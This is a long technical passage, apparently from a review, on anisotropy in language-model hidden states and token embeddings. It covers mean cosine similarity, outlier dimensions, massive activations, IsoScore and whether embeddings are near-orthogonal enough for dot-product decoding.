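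In GPT-2, the mean cosine was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine of 0.6 is about 17 times the typical value for random vectors with 768 components, the number in GPT-2's hidden states. BERT and ELMo also had mean cosines above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters without using context. The mean cosine generally rose with depth, although it was much higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last.

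Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's hidden states for two words from the same sentence were no more similar than those for two words drawn at random, so the similarity among the states did not come from shared subject matter.

Mean cosines are at least as high in larger and more recent models. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) measured cosines in 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,012 sentences, each in ten languages, and drew 5,000 random pairs of token states per layer. They report mean cosines above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model and at least 0.99 in some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 models.

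In four of the five families, the mean cosine rose rapidly after the input, stayed high through most of the network and fell sharply in the last two layers. GPT-2 had its highest value in the last layer, so the pattern depends on the model. The fifth family, XGLM, varied more, and XGLM-4.5B dipped to 0.57 in the middle of the network. This is hard to reconcile with a value above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model, unless the dip is narrow or slightly off-centre. Even so, 0.57 is about 26 times the typical cosine between random vectors in that model's 2,048 dimensions.

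The highest reported mean cosine, 0.9999, comes from Mamba, a network without attention that reads text one token at a time and updates a recurrent state of fixed size. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) gave Mamba-130M ten sentences on unrelated subjects and compared its final recurrent states. A cosine of 0.9999 is an angle of less than one degree, whereas random vectors of the same dimension would have cosines of about 0.02. When Wagh and Singh averaged the model's token outputs over each sentence, the mean cosine was 0.453, with a standard deviation of 0.328. They concluded that the anisotropy is a property of the raw state, not of the model as a whole.

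The evidence for that contrast is weak. Ten sentences form only 45 pairs, and a table in the same work lists a mean cosine of 0.9966 for the averaged outputs over 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark. Many of those pairs are related in meaning, but this is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.453. The high value for the final states is better supported, since the same table lists 0.9992 for them.

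States with a cosine near 1 can still carry usable information. Wagh and Singh trained a classifier on the final states for a two-way sentiment task, and it reached 79% accuracy in a single run, compared with roughly 50% expected from guessing. It could not have done this if the states were effectively constant. A small classifier trained on the same kind of state to judge whether sentences were grammatical assigned all 1,043 test sentences to the more common class.

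### Where the shared direction comes from

One explanation starts from the way language models learn rare words. At its output, a model converts dot products into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1. After each prediction, plain gradient descent changes the output vector wⱼ of token j by

Δwⱼ = η (yⱼ − pⱼ) h

Here h is the hidden state, pⱼ is the probability the model gave token j, yⱼ is 1 if token j is correct and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly all of its vector's updates are small steps along −h. The vectors of other rare tokens move in the same direction, so they drift together. If a model uses the same matrix for its input embeddings, the drift also enters its hidden states.

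*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) attributes this account to Gao et al. (2019) and Biś et al. (2021). Biś et al. also found that subtracting the average vector left the representations nearly isotropic.

The optimiser can add to the drift. The updates in the formula sum to zero over the whole vocabulary, because the yⱼ and the pⱼ each sum to 1, so plain gradient descent cannot move the average of the output vectors. Most developers train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps relative to those of frequent tokens, and the updates no longer cancel. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) trace anisotropy to Adam and propose a variant, Coupled Adam, that suppresses it. Holmström and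 colleagues suggest using such an optimiser to test how anisotropy affects a model, a question that comparisons of existing models cannot settle.

Both explanations depend on a vocabulary that contains rare tokens, so Godey and colleagues examined models that build their representations from characters or bytes. All of these models were substantially anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than those that predicted words or word pieces. Every layer of every speech model they tested, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, also had a mean cosine of at least 0.2, so rare words cannot be the whole cause of anisotropy.

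Their alternative concerns attention heads, which need large differences between query–key dot products to focus on a few tokens. If the incoming hidden states have mean x̄, the average query is W_Q x̄ + b_Q and the average key is W_K x̄ + b_K, where W_Q and W_K are the head's weight matrices and b_Q and b_K are its constant offsets. A large shared component x̄ can therefore lengthen the queries and keys and increase their dot products.

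To test this, Godey and colleagues took an untrained BERT layer, fed it 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings, and added the same random vector to every embedding. As they lengthened that vector, the attention weights became more concentrated. At every length, the outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than the inputs. They also followed a BERT-type model through its training. The average query and average key came to point the same way in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last layers, while attention became more concentrated in all layers.

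These experiments make it plausible that training favours a shared direction because it helps attention focus. They do not show how the drift begins, because adding a short vector had little effect on the untrained layer. An earlier version of the work, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), acknowledges that the untrained-layer analysis leaves out training dynamics. The training analysis follows only one run. Attention sharpened as the drift developed in that run, so the analysis cannot establish which caused the other.

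Godey and colleagues also report that in some models, such as HuBERT and Whisper-base, anisotropy does not follow the drift from layer to layer. They measured drift as the length of the mean of the raw states, which also depends on how long the states are in each layer. A layer of short states can have a short mean and a high mean cosine, so this result is consistent with the identity for the mean cosine, which rules out anisotropy without a shared direction.

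### The dispute over "inherent"

Machina and Mercer disputed the claim in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024), reporting that the large models in the Pythia family, which are ordinary transformer language models, have isotropic embedding spaces. If "inherent" means that self-attention always produces anisotropy, one such model refutes the claim. Godey and colleagues had also found exceptions among vision transformers. MiT appeared to be isotropic, and ViT had a low mean cosine in every layer.

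Anisotropy does not require self-attention either. ELMo and Mamba do not use self-attention, yet their hidden states had mean cosine similarities above zero. Most of the convolutional image networks that Godey and colleagues tested were isotropic, but the early layers of ResNet-50 were clearly anisotropic.

Later studies have found more anisotropic transformers but have not resolved the disagreement. Diera and colleagues found that no layer in their three code models was close to isotropic, which they describe as consistent with Godey and colleagues' findings. This supports the view that anisotropy is common but has no bearing on the exceptions.

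*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to changing the suspected cause. It compares Llama models before and after additional training that let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. After this training, the average similarity between randomly chosen words was higher in every layer. But the training also changed the task from predicting the next token to filling in masked ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

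The evidence favours Machina and Mercer's claim that anisotropy is not inherent to transformers. Strong anisotropy is still the usual finding in transformer language models, though, so anyone who wants to assume isotropic hidden states needs to measure the particular model and layer.

### What remains after the mean is removed

The mean cosine measures how strong the shared direction is, but not how the states vary around it. If half the vectors in a set equal u and the other half equal −u, their mean cosine is zero, but they all lie on one line. Adding the same long vector to every member of a perfectly isotropic set pushes the mean cosine close to 1, although subtracting that vector would restore the original set.

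Two of the models that Holmström and colleagues measured come close to this second contrast. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 dimensions and a mean cosine of 0.99. Holmström and colleagues subtracted the mean and counted how many principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, it took to cover 98% of the remaining variance. The count was 3,477 for OPT-6.7B and 2 for Qwen3-8B. The procedure never returns fewer than two, so the true number for Qwen3-8B may be one.

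These counts put upper bounds on the effective dimensions. If two directions account for 98% of the variance, tr(Σ²) is at least 0.48 (tr Σ)², so the effective dimension is at most 2.1. The last column of the table gives the same kind of bound for the other models, each at the layer where its representations of different languages overlap most.

| Model | Typical random cosine, 1/√d | Mean cosine | Components for 90% / 98% of variance | Effective dimension, at most |
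|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.031 | 0.86 | 2 / 20 | 2.5 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.022 | 0.90 | 1,015 / 1,702 | 1,240 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.016 | 0.95 | 2 / 2 | 2.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.022 | 0.99 | 2 / 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.016 | 0.99 | 2 / 2 | 2.1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.016 | 0.99 | 2,144 / 3,477 | 2,610 |

The limits for OPT-6.7B and XGLM-4.5B are loose. In OPT-6.7B, a single direction could hold up to 77% of the variance without changing either count, which would make the effective dimension only about 1.7. The low values are reliable, but they do not describe the angle between every pair of centred states. Long vectors contribute most to a covariance matrix, so a few very long states or very large coordinates can reduce the effective dimension to 2 even when most pairs are far from parallel.

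A state with a low effective dimension can still contain a lot of readable information. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the language of a sentence from its hidden state. They examined layers of BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3-3B where two components held at least 98% of the variance. Classifiers did no better than chance among the ten languages when they used those two components, but were 96 to 99% accurate when they used the remaining directions.

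### IsoScore and clusters

Rudman and co-authors (2022) criticised average cosine and several related measures as flawed tests of isotropy and proposed IsoScore instead. As Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, describe it, the calculation lists the variance along each principal component, scales the list to length √d, and takes its distance from a list of ones. Writing D for the effective dimension, the squared distance is 2d − 2√(dD), so the score depends on the data only through D. In Rudman and co-authors' scaling it becomes

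IsoScore = (D − 1)/(d − 1)

The score is 0 when all variance lies along one direction and 1 when variance is equal in all d directions. It uses variances around the mean, so it does not detect a shared mean direction, which still requires the mean cosine.

Coskun and colleagues computed IsoScores for five open models with three to eight billion parameters, using the hidden state at the last token of multiple-choice questions. Scores were about 0.004 in early layers and peaked at about 0.012 in the middle layers. For the three models with 4,096 dimensions, these scores correspond to about 17 and 50 effective dimensions. If the hidden states had similar lengths after subtracting the mean, their typical cosines would be about 0.24 and 0.14, compared with 0.016 for random vectors. Subtracting the mean would therefore not make these hidden states nearly orthogonal.

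Qwen3-8B has an effective dimension of at most 2.1 in one study and in the tens in the other, but the two studies sampled its hidden states differently. Holmström and colleagues pooled tokens from all positions in their sentences, so a few unusually long states could dominate the variance. Coskun and colleagues used one position per prompt, always just before the answer. Their prompts also had similar wording, which probably makes the states less varied than those from ordinary text. Effective dimension therefore depends on the sample of text as well as the model and layer.

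After its peak, the IsoScore dropped abruptly between two neighbouring layers in all five models, and the states clustered by answer at the same point. In Qwen3-8B the drop came between layers 23 and 24. Coskun and colleagues sorted the states into four groups automatically and compared the groups with the correct answer letters, using an index that is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. On one benchmark the index rose from 0.16 to 0.88.

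The clusters explain why the variance became more concentrated. After centring, the centres of four clusters span at most three dimensions, and as the centres move further apart, more of the variance lies in those dimensions. Coskun and colleagues found that a steeper drop went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.84), and that removing the ten largest principal components just after the drop lowered accuracy by up to 40%. In this setting, low isotropy reflects the distinction the model has to make.

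Cai and co-authors (2021) argued that contextual embeddings form separate clusters and are much closer to isotropic within each cluster than they are overall. Suppose each state is the sum of its cluster centre, which is one of ten orthogonal unit vectors, and a random vector of length 1. Two states in the same cluster then have a cosine of about 0.5, but after the centre is subtracted from each, their cosine is near zero. Decoding with the centred states requires identifying the cluster first, because each cluster has a different centre to subtract.

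### Hidden states as items and as sums

If raw hidden states are used as the codebook, high mean cosines are enough to make dot-product decoding with a threshold of ½ fail. With unit-length states and a mean cosine of 0.85, storing a single state gives states that were not stored a score of 0.85 on average. Even XGLM-4.5B's mean cosine of 0.57 exceeds the threshold. The capacity formulas for random vectors do not apply to such a codebook at any K.

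If the hidden states are sums, a shared component can produce these cosines even when the item vectors are random, as in the earlier example. To estimate how large that component must be, suppose each state is am plus 50 random unit item vectors, where m is a unit vector shared by all states and the item vectors differ from state to state. Two states then have a cosine of about a²/(a² + 50). The shared component must be about 17 times as long as an item vector to give a cosine of 0.85, and about 70 times as long to give 0.99.

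A component of that size disturbs the readings even if the items are random. At d = 4,096, an item vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with m, so the shared component shifts the item's score up or down by about 1.1, more than twice the threshold. If a is the same in every state, each item's shift is constant, and setting a separate cutoff for each item can correct for it. If a varies by 10% between states, an unpredictable error of about 0.11 remains, as large as the crosstalk from the 50 items.

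In this example, the mean cosine depends on a and the number of items, and hardly at all on the angles between the item vectors. Those angles can't be inferred from the effective dimension of the centred states either. If a network adds 100 exactly orthogonal items in independently varying amounts, and one varies 30 times as much as the others, the effective dimension is only about 1.2. If all 1,000 items of the earlier near-twin codebook vary equally, it is about 610, even though that codebook is unsafe for dot-product decoding.

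## How much of the similarity comes from a few outsized coordinates?

A high mean cosine always comes from a shared mean direction, but that direction may involve every coordinate or only one. If it involves only one, vectors that are nearly orthogonal in their other coordinates can still have a cosine close to 1.

### One contribution per coordinate

The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate:

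cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) average each coordinate's term in the cosine similarity over many random pairs of hidden states. The d averages add up to the mean cosine. If all 768 coordinates of a small model contributed equally, each would supply 0.13% of the total.

A single large coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between vectors. Suppose that 767 of 768 coordinates vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, while the last always equals b. The average dot product of two such vectors is b² and each has a squared length of about b² + 767, so their mean cosine is about b²/(b² + 767). This is 0.12 for b = 10, 0.54 for b = 30 and 0.93 for b = 100. Deleting the last coordinate brings the mean cosine back to zero.

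Timkey and van Schijndel applied the split to every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (BERT with a revised training recipe) and XLNet (which learns to predict tokens in shuffled order), using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows the layer with the highest mean cosine in each model, along with two older sets of fixed word vectors. The last column is for a second test, described below.

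| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three | r² after removing the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 1.00 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 0.99 |

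These outsized coordinates are outlier dimensions, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. GPT-2's middle layers are less extreme, but three coordinates still account for 67% to 79% of the mean cosine similarity in layers 2 to 10.

Timkey and van Schijndel report that after they removed the five coordinates that contributed most to the mean cosine, it was no higher than 0.25 in any layer of any model. This can't be true of GPT-2's input layer, where they list a mean cosine of 0.48 and the top three coordinates contribute only 16% of it. For the later layers, the result supports their conclusion that a few coordinates cause most of the anisotropy.

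### What the cosine responds to

A coordinate with the same large value in every state raises all cosines by a similar amount, so the other coordinates still determine which pairs are most similar. A large coordinate that varies between tokens can also change the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore correlated the pairs' cosines before and after removing the coordinate that contributed most to them. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain.

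For BERT's layer 11 this share is 5%, and for XLNet's last layer it is 3%. In GPT-2's last layer it is 82% after removing one coordinate but 23% after removing three. (The published values for three and five coordinates are identical for every transformer, which may be an error in one of the columns.)

To test whether the model's predictions depend on the same coordinates, they also set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Outlier dimensions often mattered more than ordinary coordinates, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest. Decoding raw states from these layers with dot products therefore mostly compares values that have little effect on the model's output.

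### Information spread over all components

Outlier dimensions also break an assumption separate from near-orthogonality, that each item's information is spread evenly over its components. In a hypervector of +1s and −1s, each of the d components supplies 1/d of the item's score, so losing 100 of 10,000 components lowers the score from 1 to 0.99 and reduces the d in the capacity formulas by 1%. This tolerance is one reason hyperdimensional computing suits hardware that makes occasional errors.

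In a codebook whose vectors have ±30 in one component and ±1 in the other 767, all with random signs, the mean cosine is zero, but the large component supplies 54% of a stored item's score. When a single item is stored, about half of the absent items share its sign in that component, and nearly all of those score above the threshold of ½. Removing that component would improve decoding, because the remaining 767 form an ordinary hypervector.

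Deleting an outlier dimension from a trained network can do serious damage, because later layers may depend on it. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT-family models in *BERT Busters*. Each layer in these models ends with a normalisation step that standardises the vector, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for coordinates where both the scaling factor and the bias were unusually large across many layers, and set those coordinates to zero throughout the model.

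BERT-base had two such coordinates. Disabling them changed 48 of its 110 million parameters and raised its loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85. After Kovaleva and colleagues trained BERT-base further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, disabling the two coordinates cut its accuracy from 84% to 56%. Disabling them before this training lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so the model could learn the task nearly as well without them.

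When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two coordinates in XLNet, its loss also rose, from 5.2 to 8.4. Timkey and van Schijndel found a negligible effect in the same model, but they changed one late layer at a time, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the coordinates in every layer. In BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling the outliers only in the last layer did little harm and that the damage grew as they included earlier layers. Outlier dimensions can therefore be important to a network's earlier computation even if they have little effect at its end.

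*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that in BERT and RoBERTa, a token's value at these outlier coordinates correlated with how often the token appeared in the training data. Disabling the outliers made the models predict common tokens more often and rare ones less often.

To test whether token frequency affects outliers, they trained small BERT models from scratch on altered data. In a model trained on ordinary sentences, disabling the worst outlier lowered accuracy on the same sentence task from 79.6% to 66.9%. When they replaced many frequent tokens with rare ones before training, accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 74.4%. They acknowledge that this second model was worse to begin with, which may explain part of the difference. In a third model, they made the token that separates sentences about ten times rarer.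 It developed fewer damaging outliers, but disabling the remaining one lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%. Frequency seems to influence outliers, but making frequent tokens rarer didn't consistently reduce the models' dependence on outliers.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described a more extreme kind of outlier in larger models. These massive activations are enormous values at a few fixed coordinates in the hidden states of only a few tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) restates their criterion that a value must exceed 100 in magnitude and be at least 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found such values at two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

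The values hardly change with the input, so they act as a constant that the model adds to its computation. Later tokens also direct much of their attention weight to the few tokens that carry these values, a pattern called an attention sink. The 2026 conference paper *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* attributes the pairing of these values with attention sinks to the common design in which each part of a layer normalises its input first. Without that design, the two no longer occur together.

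Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced massive activations to a single layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where the first token's values grow by a factor of several hundred. Later layers add their outputs to the token's hidden state without changing it much, so the large values persist. From layer 7 on, this hidden state points in nearly the same direction for inputs from quite different tasks. Qwen3-4B has no special start token, so the shared direction cannot simply come from a shared first word.

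In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason for the fixed direction. They examined the input to the feedforward part that produces the massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the first token's input was 8.8 at coordinate 894 and below 2 in size at every other coordinate. They then fed the feedforward part random numbers. The output contained massive activations when the largest number was at coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other coordinates.

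This feedforward part multiplies two weighted sums of its input together. If one input value x is very large, both sums grow in proportion to x, so their product grows as x². The other inputs then matter less and less, and the output's direction approaches one that depends only on the weights. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this direction is within about 0.3 degrees of a single column of the output weight matrix. Mao and colleagues found such a controlling coordinate in all six models they tested, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters.

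It is less clear what networks gain from massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that during pre-training, massive activations grow together with the model's resistance to deliberate disturbances of its token embeddings. This correlation doesn't show that the activations cause the resistance.

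Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, use coordinates with extreme values to control a model. They first set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Removing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 73% to 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Removing the tenth most damaging lowered it by only about four points. Choosing the worst of thousands of coordinates on 50 questions per subject exaggerates the small effects, but it can't explain a 51-point fall. Dependence on single coordinates is therefore not limited to models of BERT's generation.

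Some of these coordinates seem to carry content. In Gemma-2-2B, coordinate 334 reached 2,048 on the start token of a biology question and was also high (130 to 147) on words such as "biology" and "Krebs". Roh and colleagues steered the model by adding the difference between its average states on desired and undesired examples. In 34 of the 57 subjects, accuracy was higher when they changed only the coordinates with the largest average values than when they changed all coordinates. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 9% of the time, so the advantage is uncertain.

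### Every token or only a few

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes massive activations from outlier dimensions that are large in nearly all tokens, which it calls residual sinks. Qwen3-235B-A22B has both. Two coordinates exceed 1,000 on the first token, and one of them is also large on most other tokens. GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next have residual sinks but no prominent massive activations.

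The two kinds affect the usual similarity measures differently. In every row of the table, 4,095 coordinates vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and only the remaining coordinate differs between rows.

| Remaining coordinate | Mean cosine | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 64 in every token | 0.50 | 4,095 |
| +64 or −64 at random in every token | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 in one token out of 128, ordinary elsewhere | 0.00006 | 2.3 |

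If one token in 128 has a massive activation, the mean cosine barely changes, because both tokens in a random pair have it only about once in 16,000 pairs. But the activation dominates the variance, which may explain why Holmström and colleagues found an effective dimension of about 2 in Qwen3-8B.

That model's mean cosine was 0.99, which a few unusual tokens could not have produced. Timkey and van Schijndel found more direct evidence in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, where the mean cosine was above 0.99 between tokens in the first position but still 0.62 between tokens in other positions.

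Averaging hidden states over a whole text makes the two kinds harder to tell apart. If each text has 128 tokens and the first token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, as in the last row, every average has a value of about 7.8 in that coordinate, while the other coordinates shrink to about 0.09. The averages then have a mean cosine of about 0.66.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest why residual sinks occur. Current language models normalise a hidden state before each part of a layer. They divide it by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. A large coordinate increases the divisor and so shrinks all the others. The learned weight can then remove the large coordinate itself. Qiu and colleagues found weights as low as 0.006 at outlier dimensions, compared with an average of about 1.

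In the first example, with b = 30, normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates from about 1 to 0.68, and a weight of 0.006 then cuts the large one to 0.12. The mean cosine falls from 0.54 to nearly zero. A network's layers can therefore receive nearly orthogonal inputs even when the raw hidden states look very similar. Anyone decoding the raw states has to deal with an outlier that the network largely suppresses before using the state.

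### Anisotropy without outlier dimensions

Removing outliers helps only if they cause the similarity. The earlier vectors, with components spread uniformly between 0 and 1, have cosines near 0.75 although no coordinate stands out. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, found a similar pattern in mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT. They averaged hidden states over sentences from Wikipedia and split the cosine by coordinate. In mBERT's output layer, seven outlier dimensions contributed about 0.10 of a mean cosine of 0.61. In XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, two coordinates contributed about 0.98 of a mean cosine of 0.99.

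Researchers disagree about whether mBERT has outlier dimensions. Hämmerl and colleagues found some, but according to them, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) found high anisotropy in both mBERT and XLM-R and outliers only in XLM-R. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used the version of mBERT that distinguishes capital letters, while Rajaee and Pilehvar used the one that doesn't. They also averaged over sentences, which reduces the standard deviation and makes it easier for a coordinate to count as an outlier.

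The share also depends on the layer. At layer 8, on a different set of sentences, Hämmerl and colleagues found that two coordinates supplied 0.55 of mBERT's mean cosine of 0.73. At the output layer, most of the similarity comes from non-outlier coordinates, so the dispute over which coordinates to call outliers makes little difference there.

### Training models without outliers

Large activations make it hard to store a model's values with few bits, so several groups have tried to prevent them. Qiu and colleagues compared ways to do this on a two-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens. A lower loss means better predictions.

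| Change to the model | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipping values at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipping values at 100 | training failed | – |
| Replacing normalisation with a function of each coordinate alone | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

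Suppressing outliers directly made the model worse. The last three methods give the model another way to rescale its values. Gated attention multiplies the attention output by learned factors that depend on the input, and GatedNorm does the same to the output of each normalisation step. PreAffine adds a learned weight for each coordinate before normalisation, so large values can move from the hidden states into the model's parameters. All three reduced outliers and slightly improved the loss, which supports the view that networks use outliers for rescaling. Qiu and colleagues do not explain why this rescaling is needed during training.

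GatedNorm also helped in a model with about 25 billion parameters that already had gated attention. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 52.7 to 54.8, although more than a third of that gain came from one mathematics test.

Changing the optimiser is another approach. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines the Muon optimiser with two other changes. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens had no extreme outliers and, according to the survey, no loss of performance. Muon alone did not remove outliers sufficiently.

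*S2D* (2026) proposes a correction for existing models that avoids training from scratch. It also compares CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and reports more severe outliers in image–text models with longer pre-training. These models also differ in their training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training length.

The largest activation is only a rough guide to whether these methods make hidden states less similar. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, a single coordinate 64 times the typical size produces a mean cosine of 0.5 if it occurs in every token. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, has a maximum activation of only 38.5, yet one of its coordinates is consistently larger than all the others.

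## Are token embeddings and weight vectors near-orthogonal?

Token embeddings and weight vectors are fixed after training, so the angles between them, unlike those between hidden states, don't depend on the input text.

### Strong diagonals in GPT-2

Knittel and co-authors looked for hyperdimensional structure in the weights of GPT-2 small in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024). They multiplied the token embedding matrix, the attention matrices and the feedforward output matrices by their own transposes. Each product contains the dot products between all the vectors in a matrix, with their squared lengths on the diagonal. If the vectors were exactly orthogonal, every other entry would be zero. The paper shows pictures of strong diagonals for the attention and feedforward matrices, but no such picture for the token embeddings.

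A strong diagonal in a picture of the similarity matrix is weak evidence of near-orthogonality. If every pair of unit vectors had a cosine of 0.27, the diagonal would still be almost four times as large as the other entries. The picture also doesn't show whether the small entries mostly have the same sign. If they do, their crosstalk would add up instead of cancelling.

Knittel and co-authors also report that the mean of the token embeddings, and of the hidden states for several prompts, is below 0.05. They discuss this in connection with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's components from each component. If the reported mean is an average of this kind, it rules out only a shared offset along (1, 1, …, 1). The embeddings could still share an offset such as (5, −5, 5, −5, …), which averages zero but raises every pairwise cosine. If 0.05 is instead a limit on each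 component of the average embedding, that average could be 0.05 × √768 ≈ 1.4 long. GPT-2's embeddings have an average length of 3.96, so their mean cosine could still be about 0.12.

*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) measured the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in each of 13 models. In GPT-2 small, the cosines had a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054, compared with 0 and 0.036 for random vectors of the same dimension. The embeddings therefore have a strong shared mean direction. Subtracting that direction would leave a typical cosine of about 0.07 or less, which is closer to that of random vectors. The embeddings' lengths vary by only about 11% around the average, so the equal-length condition holds fairly well.

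### Neurons as sums of token embeddings

The dot product of a feedforward neuron's input weight vector with the hidden state determines the neuron's response. A neuron whose weight vector was a bundle of token embeddings would respond to any token in the bundle. Knittel and co-authors searched for such bundles by greedily adding up token embeddings to match each neuron's weights. For over 80% of the neurons in the first layer, the sum reached a cosine of at least 0.5 with the weight vector.

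They report no control with random vectors, even though a search through 50,257 tokens finds good matches by chance. If the embeddings were random 768-component vectors, the 20 best matches for any direction would each have a cosine of about 0.13 with it, and their sum would have a cosine of about 0.5.

The shared mean direction of the real embeddings changes this calculation. The sum of any 20 of them has a cosine of about 0.94 with the mean direction, so a neuron whose weights have a cosine of 0.55 with that direction would pass the test with almost any choice of tokens. A neuron orthogonal to it would be much harder to match, and chance would give a cosine of only about 0.2. The 80% figure could therefore reflect learned bundles, or merely that neurons and embeddings lean in the same direction. Repeating the search with the real embeddings but with the components of each neuron's weight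 vector shuffled would help distinguish these explanations.

### High and low similarity in 45 models

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) surveyed the input embeddings of 45 language models. For each model, it computed a threshold ε, the mean of the pairwise cosines plus two standard deviations. Random vectors in d dimensions would have ε = 2/√d. The models fell into two groups, 14 with ε above 0.2 and 31 with ε below 0.1.

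| Model | d | Same matrix for input and output | ε | 2/√d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | yes | 0.282 | 0.044 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2,048 | yes | 0.210 | 0.044 | 4.8 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | no | 0.063 | 0.044 | 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | no | 0.281 | 0.037 | 7.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | no | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | no | 0.055 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
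| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | yes | 0.074 | 0.027 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | no | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | no | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | no | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |

GPT-2 is not among the 45 models, but its ε, calculated from Luisto's figures, is 0.38, well inside the high group. The gap between 0.1 and 0.2 may be specific to the surveyed models, because the same calculation places three older models that Luisto measured inside it, RoBERTa-base (0.13), T5-base (0.16) and T5-small (0.18).

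Within the low group, ε tends to fall as the dimension grows, but more slowly than the value for random vectors. It is 1.4 to 1.7 times the random value in models with 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions and 2.0 to 4.5 times in those with 8,192 or more, so the embeddings of the widest models are less orthogonal relative to chance. Guha, by contrast, takes the fall in ε as a sign that larger models favour tighter orthogonality over the capacity to store more directions, while leaving the cause open.

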